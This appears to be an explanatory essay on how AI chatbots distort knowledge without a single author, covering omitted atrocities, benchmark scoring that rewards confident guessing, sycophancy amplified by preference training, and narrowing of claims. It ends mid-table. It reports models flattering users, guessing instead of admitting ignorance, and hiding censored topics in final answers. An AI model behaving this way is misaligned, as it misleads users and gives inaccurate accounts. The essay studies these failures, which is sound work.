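# Distortions of knowledge that AI systems cause without a single author: how they arise, and how they are detected, assigned, named and corrected

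## What makes a distortion of knowledge structural

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots on them, and people ask these chatbots questions they once took to encyclopedias, search engines or teachers. Most complaints about the answers concern falsehoods, such as an invented date or a court case that never happened. But a large set of answers can also do damage when almost all of them are true, if they all lean the same way or leave out the same thing.

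A structural distortion is a systematic error, slant or omission across many AI outputs. It comes from how companies train and sell AI systems and how people use them, not from one author or one mistake. If some answers overstate a country's wealth and others understate it, the error isn't systematic, and readers who compare answers will get close to the truth. If all of them overstate it, comparing answers only makes readers more confident in the error.

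Research on AI risk already uses the word "structural". In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued against sorting all harm into misuse, where somebody uses the technology badly, and accident, where the system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. Railways before the First World War fit neither label. On one disputed reading, their interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that in such cases the level of risk would stay much the same if one agent changed its behaviour. It may help more to ask how the dangerous conditions arose than what triggered the harm.

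### Lies, errors and campaigns

People already know roughly what to do about more familiar failures of knowledge.

| Case | Author | Evidence that exposes it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie: a minister denies a massacre that he ordered | The minister | A memo or a witness showing that he knew | A retraction, and less trust in him afterwards |
| A factual error: a textbook dates the massacre to 1923 instead of 1932 | The writer or typesetter who slipped | A comparison of the sentence with the record | The right date in the next printing |
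| An influence campaign: a ministry pays for a hundred websites that deny the massacre | The ministry, behind its fronts | Payments, instructions, shared servers | Removal of the network, and publicity about who ran it |

Each remedy depends on finding someone who knew better, a wrong sentence, or a plan. A constructed example shows what happens when none of these exists.

### A million answers about one country

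Suppose a country's government seized the harvest in the 1930s and caused a famine that killed a tenth of the population. In one year, a million people ask chatbots for a short history of the country. Every sentence in the answers is true, but 950,000 of the answers leave out the famine. Each answer has room for only six events, and historians could name twenty that matter. Anyone who complained about a single answer would therefore get the fair reply that it is a summary and that the six events in it matter too.

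Whether that is a distortion depends on what the chatbots are compared with. Suppose that 60% of the short histories that historians write at the same length mention the famine. In a million short histories, historians would have left it out of 400,000, while the chatbots left it out of 950,000, which is 550,000 more. A reader can see the problem only by looking at many answers together. One answer reveals almost nothing, since an omission is only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, times as likely from a chatbot as from a historian. But the chance that ten independent answers in a row all omit the famine is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with chatbots and 0.40¹⁰, or about 0.01%, with historians, a ratio of about 5,700 to one.

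The harm also affects the group as a whole. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, treats the justification of beliefs as distributed among the members of a community, and the example supports this. If five people discuss the country over dinner and each has read a different historian's summary, the chance that none of them has read about the famine is 0.40⁵, or about 1%, so someone will almost always bring it up. If each has asked a chatbot instead, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

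The remedies in the table don't work here. There is no liar, because no sentence is false and nobody behind the answers believed any of them were. (Some legal scholars call output that misleads without intent "careless speech".) A fact-checker would pass all million answers, and if she persuaded the company to add the famine to one of them, the rate of omission would fall only from 95% to 94.9999%. An investigator looking for a campaign would find no budget and no instructions. In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli makes the related complaint that AI ethics is too preoccupied with particular instances of harmful systems to see the structural roots of injustice.

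Real answers show a milder version of the same pattern. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two accounts of each, a factual one and a revisionist one that some government or movement has promoted. They asked five medium-sized models about every event in eleven formats, from a plain question to a museum label, and had three other models judge which account each answer was closer to. With neutral prompts, between 10.6% and 31.6% of answers, depending on the model, were not closer to the factual account. Very few of these endorsed the revisionist account outright (0.8% to 4.2%). Most softened or dropped the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally good. For example, an answer might describe a genocide as "population displacement during conflict", which is technically not false.

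These figures are rough. No professional historian took part, and the three judges gave identical scores on the finer four-point scale only 59% of the time. The models are also well behind today's best. Still, outright falsehoods were rare in every model, and a fact-checker looking for false sentences would have missed most of what went wrong. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the rate of non-factual answers rose to between 81% and 97%, but the person who asked is, in a sense, the author of those answers.

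Models can share a slant even when no particular fact is missing. De Duro, Franchino and colleagues (2026) found in *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models* that all the models they analysed tended to be strongly positive, which may play down the seriousness of sensitive topics.

The choice of baseline deserves suspicion in all such work. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared models with each other. They counted an omission when a model's description of a political figure lacked some praise or accusation that 80% of the models mentioned. This method catches a model that departs from the rest, but it would miss the famine if nearly all models left it out.

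### From the written record to an answer

A famine can drop out of AI systems' answers even if nobody removes it. The following example tracks an invented figure, the share of short histories that mention the famine, which starts at 60% in those written by historians.

The provider, meaning the company that trains a model or offers it to the public, begins by collecting text. Its engineers decide what to gather and filter out, favouring text that is plentiful, easy to obtain and clean, but other people's earlier decisions have already settled much of the choice. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, describes a supply chain in which people must write a text, archive it, digitise it and make it findable before it can enter a training set. Testimony on paper in a minority language is at a disadvantage at every step. This may be one reason why AI texts on cultural heritage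 often follow dominant narratives and marginalise contested ones, as *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) reports. Ortu and colleagues likewise suspect that thin English-language documentation makes models more prone to revisionist framing, but they did not test this, and the result for Iran, the worst in their data, rests on a single event. Suppose that 20% of the accounts in the collection mention the famine.

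Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection. Engineers choose the size of the model and the mixture of data, but the only thing that earns a reward is accurate prediction. For each piece of text the procedure computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually followed. Treat "mentions the famine" as a single prediction. The average penalty is then

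−0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.2. A perfectly trained model would therefore mention the famine in 20% of its accounts, because that is how often the collection does. What historians consider important plays no part in the formula.

In preference training, the provider writes guidelines and has people, or models standing in for them, compare answers. Further training then makes the highly rated answers more likely. Raters reward what they can see, such as clarity, politeness and apparent correctness. A rater who has never heard of the famine cannot mark an answer down for omitting it, and one who has may still prefer the more cheerful summary. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, gives a more general reason to expect losses: models tend to produce output near the centre of the distribution they learned from. Suppose the share falls by half,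 to 10%.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, where the system fetches documents in response to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The provider chooses the search index and the ranking, while website owners decide whether to let its crawler in. Ranking favors documents that closely match the question, so a request for a short history tends to bring back other short histories, which may well have the same gap. How models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque, according to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026).

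Product settings are the last influence. They include hidden standing instructions, safety filters, the default length of an answer and the choice of which model version most users get. Product managers and lawyers decide on these settings with cost, speed, customer satisfaction and legal risk in mind. The format of an answer also seems to matter. In the tests by Ortu and colleagues, social media posts and museum labels departed from the factual account more often than fact checks and history textbooks did. If a shorter default length halves the share again, it falls to 5%, which gives the million answers.

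If the text collection alone were repaired, so that it was as good as the historians' own summaries, 15% of answers would mention the famine. If instead either the raters were better or the length limit were more generous, 10% would. Real stages surely do not multiply this neatly, but the arithmetic illustrates the test from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because no one agent's better behaviour would bring the share anywhere near 60%.

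### Three meanings of attribution

The word "attribution" often comes up when people ask where the omission came from, and it is used for three different tasks. Causal tracing is the search for the data, training stage or product decision that produced a distortion. (Researchers who study the insides of models also use the phrase for one specific technique, but here it has a broader sense.) Assignment of responsibility means deciding who must answer for the distortion or repair it. Source credit means showing whose work an answer draws on, usually with a citation or link.

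Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) complained in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that machine-learning researchers use "attribution" to mean both citing sources and finding influential training data. A document can support an answer without having been in the training data, and a training document can influence an answer on an unrelated subject.

Omissions cause a further difficulty. The scheme of Worledge and colleagues scores a stretch of the output against each source and treats the pairs that reach a threshold as attributions. The missing famine has no stretch of text to score. Researchers can use such a method to explain the six events in an answer, but to explain the absence of a seventh, they have to compare many answers under different conditions.

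Better source credit would not supply the missing famine either. *Zero click* describes a student who looks up a health condition and gets an AI summary that shows neither the author nor the source. Authors left out this way have a grievance that links would help with, but an answer with six perfect links can still omit the famine.

Tracing where a distortion arose helps to settle who is responsible for it, but the two questions are separate. Suppose tracing shows that the largest loss occurred in text collection. An archive never scanned its papers, engineers filtered out obscure pages, and executives set the budget for both the filtering and the checking. These facts do not determine who should repair the loss.

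### What would count against calling an effect structural

Calling a distortion "structural" explains something only if evidence could rule the label out, and evidence of intent would do so. If a leak showed that engineers had been instructed to leave out the famine, the omission would be a deliberate campaign, however many stages it passed through.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that displays its intermediate reasoning, on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For 12 topics the system returned an error or nothing at all. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. This did not happen with any of the 20 harmless comparison topics. Such a gap between reasoning and answer looks like policy when it occurs on subjects that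 a government suppresses. But the comparison group is so small that, even if the same 11% rate applied to it, it would show no cases about one time in ten by chance. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the constraint came from the training text, from later training on policy or from a filter.

Finding that one faulty or badly set component causes a distortion would also count against calling it structural. The natural test is to change a component and see whether the distortion goes away. Noels and colleagues queried Google's Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and again with the default filters on, and refusals to describe political figures were clearly more common with the filters on. The two runs also used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference. But many of the extra refusals arrived as error messages, which come from a filter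 rather than the model, so whoever controls the filter settings can fix those refusals.

Differences between products can also help narrow the search for a distortion's source. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) compared how four families of models rated the credibility of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. The Fast versions of Grok, which most users of the social network X get by default, gave it scores of 70 to 75, two to five times as high as those from all the other models. When one company's default product scores so differently from its rivals, the company's own choices are the first place to look, whether or not anyone there intended the result.

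Some cases are mixed. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when the user writes in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when the user writes in Traditional Chinese. A censor deliberately kept these topics out of Simplified Chinese text, but the Western provider presumably did not intend its models to avoid them, and the censor could not now reverse that by changing his mind. The original suppression had an author, but its spread into foreign chatbots is better described as structural.

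Structural distortions cannot be sharply separated from other kinds. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks for which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Vidotto considers these distortions structural, not intentional, but concedes that a company can deliberately choose a training reward without foreseeing its aggregate effect, and that in an authoritarian state the decision to train on censored text is itself intentional.

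In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The definition doesn't require that, because structural pressure can explain a decision that particular people still made. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors', at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

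## How training rewards confident guesses and agreement

In the famine example, pretraining reproduced a gap in the text collection and preference training widened it. The same two stages also lead models to state falsehoods confidently and to tell users they are right. Both can happen without bad data or bad motives. Developers reward approximations of what users need, such as high test scores or raters' approval, and the small mismatch affects millions of answers.

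A hallucination (a name that some researchers dispute) is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. The three errors have nothing in common, so anyone who compared them would get suspicious, but all three chatbots showed the same systematic tendency to answer rather than abstain.

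### Why pretraining on true text still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models would make errors even if every document in their training text were true. Their proof compares generating valid statements, where "valid" means true or an honest "I don't know", with sorting statements into valid and false when half come from the true training text and half are random falsehoods. Sorting seems easier because it doesn't require producing a statement. The proof turns any language model into a sorter and shows that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods.

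To sort with a language model, look up the probability that the model gives to each statement. If there are |E| possible false statements, call a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. Let s be the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly, and let err be the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

err ≥ 2s − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the model's output with the training text: it is the difference between the shares of each that lie above the threshold.

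The factor of two comes from the half-and-half pile. A false statement above the threshold makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but more than 1/|E| of what the model generates. True statements below the threshold lead to errors in a different way. If much of the true text is below the threshold, a model with a small δ must also generate about that much of its output from there. Valid statements can make up very little of that output, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be false.

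For questions about birthdays, both corrections are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so the first is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. Pretraining keeps the second small. If the model gave too much or too little weight to everything above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the −log p penalty, so a well-trained model has already removed most of the difference.

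The bound does not apply to some models. A program that always output "I don't know" or only recited its training documents would never be wrong, but it would be bad at predicting new text. A model that matched the true distribution of text perfectly would also avoid errors, but it would need an impossibly large training set.

How badly a model must sort depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell. Birthdays follow none, and no amount of reasoning about other people's birthdays will produce a missing one. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing: the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday questions will concern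 people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model, meaning a model after pretraining alone, should get about that share wrong. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ r − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where r is the share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this as an error rate of "at least 20%", which leaves out corrections that aren't always negligible. Even with δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million. The same theorem shows that a well-calibrated model can keep its errors to roughly 20%, so 20% is a good estimate but not a guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

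Models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats these facts often. They make more errors about people whose dates appear in only one obituary, or decisions recorded only in the minutes of one town meeting. A base model would probably name the capital of the famine-stricken country correctly but invent the date on which a particular village lost its harvest. The individual errors are random, but they fall mostly on the facts that appear least often in the written record.

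### Why a guess outscores silence

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know" in such cases, and to some extent it does. But most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. This scoring affects training because developers use test scores to choose their data, designs and methods, and to decide which models to adopt.

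Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), eight from two general leaderboards and two with their own leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. An admission of ignorance may get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

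The sample of ten benchmarks is small and exaggerates the problem a little. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas, which leaves little room for uncertainty. One of the leaderboards also belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which reward "I don't know". Still, companies quote the benchmarks in the sample when they announce a model.

Results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, clearly show the harm of ignoring wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues ran the four larger models below in February 2026. Their paper gives scores with and without a deduction for errors, and the percentages for those four models are calculated from these scores, to within about a point.

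| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it is wrong almost four times as often. The higher score does not reflect greater knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

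All four larger models still guessed often. When they didn't answer correctly, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than declining, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined about half the time. The models mostly became more cautious when the question stated a penalty for errors, but not cautious enough. With a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

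Newer models have replaced these four, and there is less evidence about them. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got a record 57% right on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience and had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Since at most 43% of all its answers could be wrong, the second figure presumably means that when the model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one almost nine times out of ten. If this secondhand report is correct, GPT-5.5 answers more questions correctly than earlier models but isn't much more likely to decline to answer when it doesn't have the right answer.

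Kalai and colleagues also showed why a developer might turn down a remedy that works. They had each model answer every question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A team that reports only accuracy would look ten points worse for adopting it. (Scoring that penalises errors would reverse the ranking.)

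### How much the incentive explains

Models also hallucinate for reasons unrelated to how they are scored. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult, and a later DeepSeek model that spelled the word out step by step got it right. Invented references have also been a notorious kind of hallucination, even though other texts mention books and articles repeatedly, so few should count as facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also list other causes of hallucination, including falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems too hard for any computer.

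They reply that these causes explain why a model lacks the right answer, while the scoring explains why it gives a wrong answer instead of none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point in response to two common claims. It argues that better accuracy won't eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain. For example, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Giving models a search engine reduces errors, but when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores higher than abstaining.

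This reply seems right, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from the scoring. The direct test would be to train two copies of one model under different scoring rules, whereas Kalai and colleagues only gave different instructions to finished models. Their figures also show that a company can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy. And three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which sets its own training rewards, so an explanation that puts so much weight on public benchmarks suits the company.

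### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose two flatmates quarrel and each asks a chatbot who was right. If it sides with whoever is asking, its two errors favour opposite sides, and an average over all its answers would show no bias. A tester would have to describe the same quarrel from both sides to detect the sycophancy.

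Preference training can teach a chatbot to agree with its users in three steps. First, some raters favour answers that confirm their own opinions. Next, developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers by predicting which ones raters would choose. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a limit on how far it can drift from its original behaviour.

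A small bias at the first step can become a large one at the last. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the difference between the two scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training then finds the best trade-off between score and drift, the odds of an agreeable answer change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.2/β),

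where β is the price that the developer puts on drift. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that agreed with the user 30% of the time before training would then agree 76% of the time, and with β at 0.05 it would agree 96% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that raters don't have to be especially vain for the chatbot to become a flatterer.

The classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In the human comparisons it analysed, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that such evidence is mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy increase after reinforcement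 learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, but it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or their combination is responsible.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering. In an account published in early May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Its usual evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update, but no evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

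This fits the three steps well, but it is a company's account of its own mistake, not an experiment. OpenAI had changed other things in the same update, including how the model used memory, and thought several changes might have combined to cause the problem.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Sycophancy existed before that update and continued after it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models from seven developers on personal questions. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, dishonest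 or irresponsible.

A third set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points. The last two rates count only answers that took an explicit side. That left 885 of the 3,027 answers for a typical model, although Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted in other ways.

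Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that the tests took place between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a version of GPT-4o from before the withdrawn update. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't measure how much the current ones flatter users.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on people. In two of them, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to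 apologise or make amends, by about 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined quarrels and about 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who got flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgment. In the preprint, participants praised the flattering chatbot for its objectivity about as often as they praised the critical one. Fortune (2026) quoted Dan Jurafsky, a co-author, as saying that users don't realise that flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

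The comparison group makes these effects hard to interpret. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results measure the difference between approval and condemnation, and part of that difference may come from people who softened their position after the chatbot condemned their actions.

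Comparing flattering chatbots with neutral ones gives less alarming results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day. The flattered participants were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble than those with the neutral chatbot. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

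That suggests much of the effect on judgment in the earlier experiments came from the critical chatbot. But Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral condition partly because people often read neutral replies as mild agreement. If so, the neutral chatbot may also have flattered people slightly, and the comparison would understate the effect of flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find that flattered participants were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). By the end, these participants were also nearly as willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This matters for knowledge because friends and family are the people most likely to tell someone they are wrong.

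In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

People can have good reasons to prefer validation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users complained that feedback became meaningless once the chatbot would validate any position, but others said its validation really helped with depression or trauma. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user wanted comfort or an honest opinion, so a reward model trained on it will favour agreement in both cases.

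## How training narrows the range of claims in answers

Preference training can amplify raters' slight liking for agreement into flattery. It can also amplify their slight liking for familiar text, which reduces epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers.

### Why common claims crowd out rare ones

Suppose people ask a chatbot for one reason why the western Roman Empire fell. In the text the model learned from, 60% of the explanations are invasions, 30% economic decline and 10% epidemics. (These shares are fictional, but historians take all three explanations seriously.) As in the famine example, a perfectly trained base model would give the explanations in those proportions. The −log p penalty even helps preserve rare claims to some extent, because it becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the text.

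In practice, rare claims do worse than that. Models learn a fact poorly if it appears only once in the training data, as with the birthdays. The settings for generating text can also remove claims a model has learned. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps the most likely next pieces of text until their probabilities add up to, say, 90%, and discards the rest. If each explanation were a single piece of text, epidemics would never appear in the answers, because invasions and economic decline already make up 90%.

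In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani attribute the narrowing to prediction itself, which they say favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. That describes how models generate text better than how they learn. But they also point out that the training text already leans towards the norms and views of well-off, English-speaking people in the Global North, so a claim that everyone in Addis Ababa knows may be rare in it.

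### How a liking for familiar text sharpens the odds

Preference training narrows the range further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of this to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before, and that they take text that is easy to process for truer and better. Zhang and colleagues write the score that an answer receives as

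score = quality + α × ln(old probability).

The old probability is the base model's probability for the answer, which serves as a measure of how familiar the answer sounds, and α is the strength of the bias.

The rest follows from the trade-off between score and drift that also amplified flattery. Training that finds the best trade-off multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where β is again the price on drift, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The familiarity part of the score contributes a factor of e^(α × ln(old probability)/β), which is just the old probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the old probability itself gives

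new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β).

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Their new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to a power above 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

If α equals β, for example, the power is 2. Squaring 60%, 30% and 10% gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values mean that the chatbot names invasions about 78% of the time, economic decline 20% and epidemics 2%. After training, it names invasions 36 times as often as epidemics, up from six times. If five friends each ask the question, the chance that at least one hears about epidemics falls from 41% to about 10%. In the famine example, a power of about 1.6 would be enough to cause the assumed drop from 20% to 10%.

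*Verbalized Sampling* draws its evidence for the bias from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The estimate of α, the strength of this bias, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

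This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The estimates use the average probability per piece of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimates don't give the power for a real chatbot. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case raters are rewarding clarity rather than familiarity, though the training would narrow the answers either way. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of a base model's variety in creative writing just by changing the prompt, so preference training seems to make rare answers hard to reach rather than delete them.

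In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) developed a method for finding which topics models mention less often after the training that follows pretraining. They compared base models from eight families with the versions that developers had trained further for release. They asked each model for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and repeating each 50 times. They then sorted the solutions into 48 topics and estimated how the further training changed the likelihood that each topic would be mentioned. They also tested ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, and found that such models can help preserve a broader range of solutions.

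An advantage of this design is that it compares each model with its own earlier state. But the step from base model to released model includes everything developers do after pretraining, and typicality bias is only one part of that. Base models also produce a lot of irrelevant text, which could be mistaken for variety, so Peter and colleagues counted only terms relevant to the subject.

### Counting claims the way ecologists count species

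To say how much variety the Rome answers lost, one needs a measure. The number of different answers won't do, because it is three both before and after training. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare a forest where three tree species are equally common with one where a single species makes up nearly all the trees. A solution is Hill-Shannon diversity, the exponential of entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

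where pᵢ is the share of answer i. If K answers are all equally common, D is exactly K, and otherwise it is lower. D can therefore be read as a number of equally common answers. For 60%, 30% and 10% it is about 2.5, and for 78%, 20% and 2% it is about 1.8, so preference training in the example removed roughly a quarter of the variety.

Wright, Masud and colleagues applied this measure to real answers in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised 2026). They tested 27 models from four families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics included general ones, such as nuclear weapons and free speech, and people and events from 12 countries, such as the Ethiopian runner Kenenisa Bekele and the Falklands War.

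Each model received 200 requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, once with retrieval and once without. This produced 1.7 million answers. A Llama model split the answers, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million single claims. Another program then grouped the claims by meaning, treating two as the same only if each implied the other.

That rule is stricter than the usual method, which groups texts with similar wording and subject. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one that denies it score 0.94 out of 1 for similarity, although they contradict each other. But the strict rule counts claims that overlap only partly as different, and according to an automated check, about 14% of the claims outside a cluster belonged in it. The comparisons between systems are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

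Comparing equal numbers of claims would understate the variety of the more varied models. A thousand claims might cover a repetitive model's whole range but only a small part of a varied model's. Wright and colleagues therefore used the claims that occurred only once or twice to estimate how much of each model's range their sample had covered, much as Turing's method estimates how many birthdays are missing. They then reduced the larger samples until all the models had the same coverage.

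### Chatbots compared with a search engine

For comparison, Wright and colleagues also extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic. The model averages in the table are estimates from a regression over all 27 models.

| Source of the claims | Equally common claims per topic |
|---|---|
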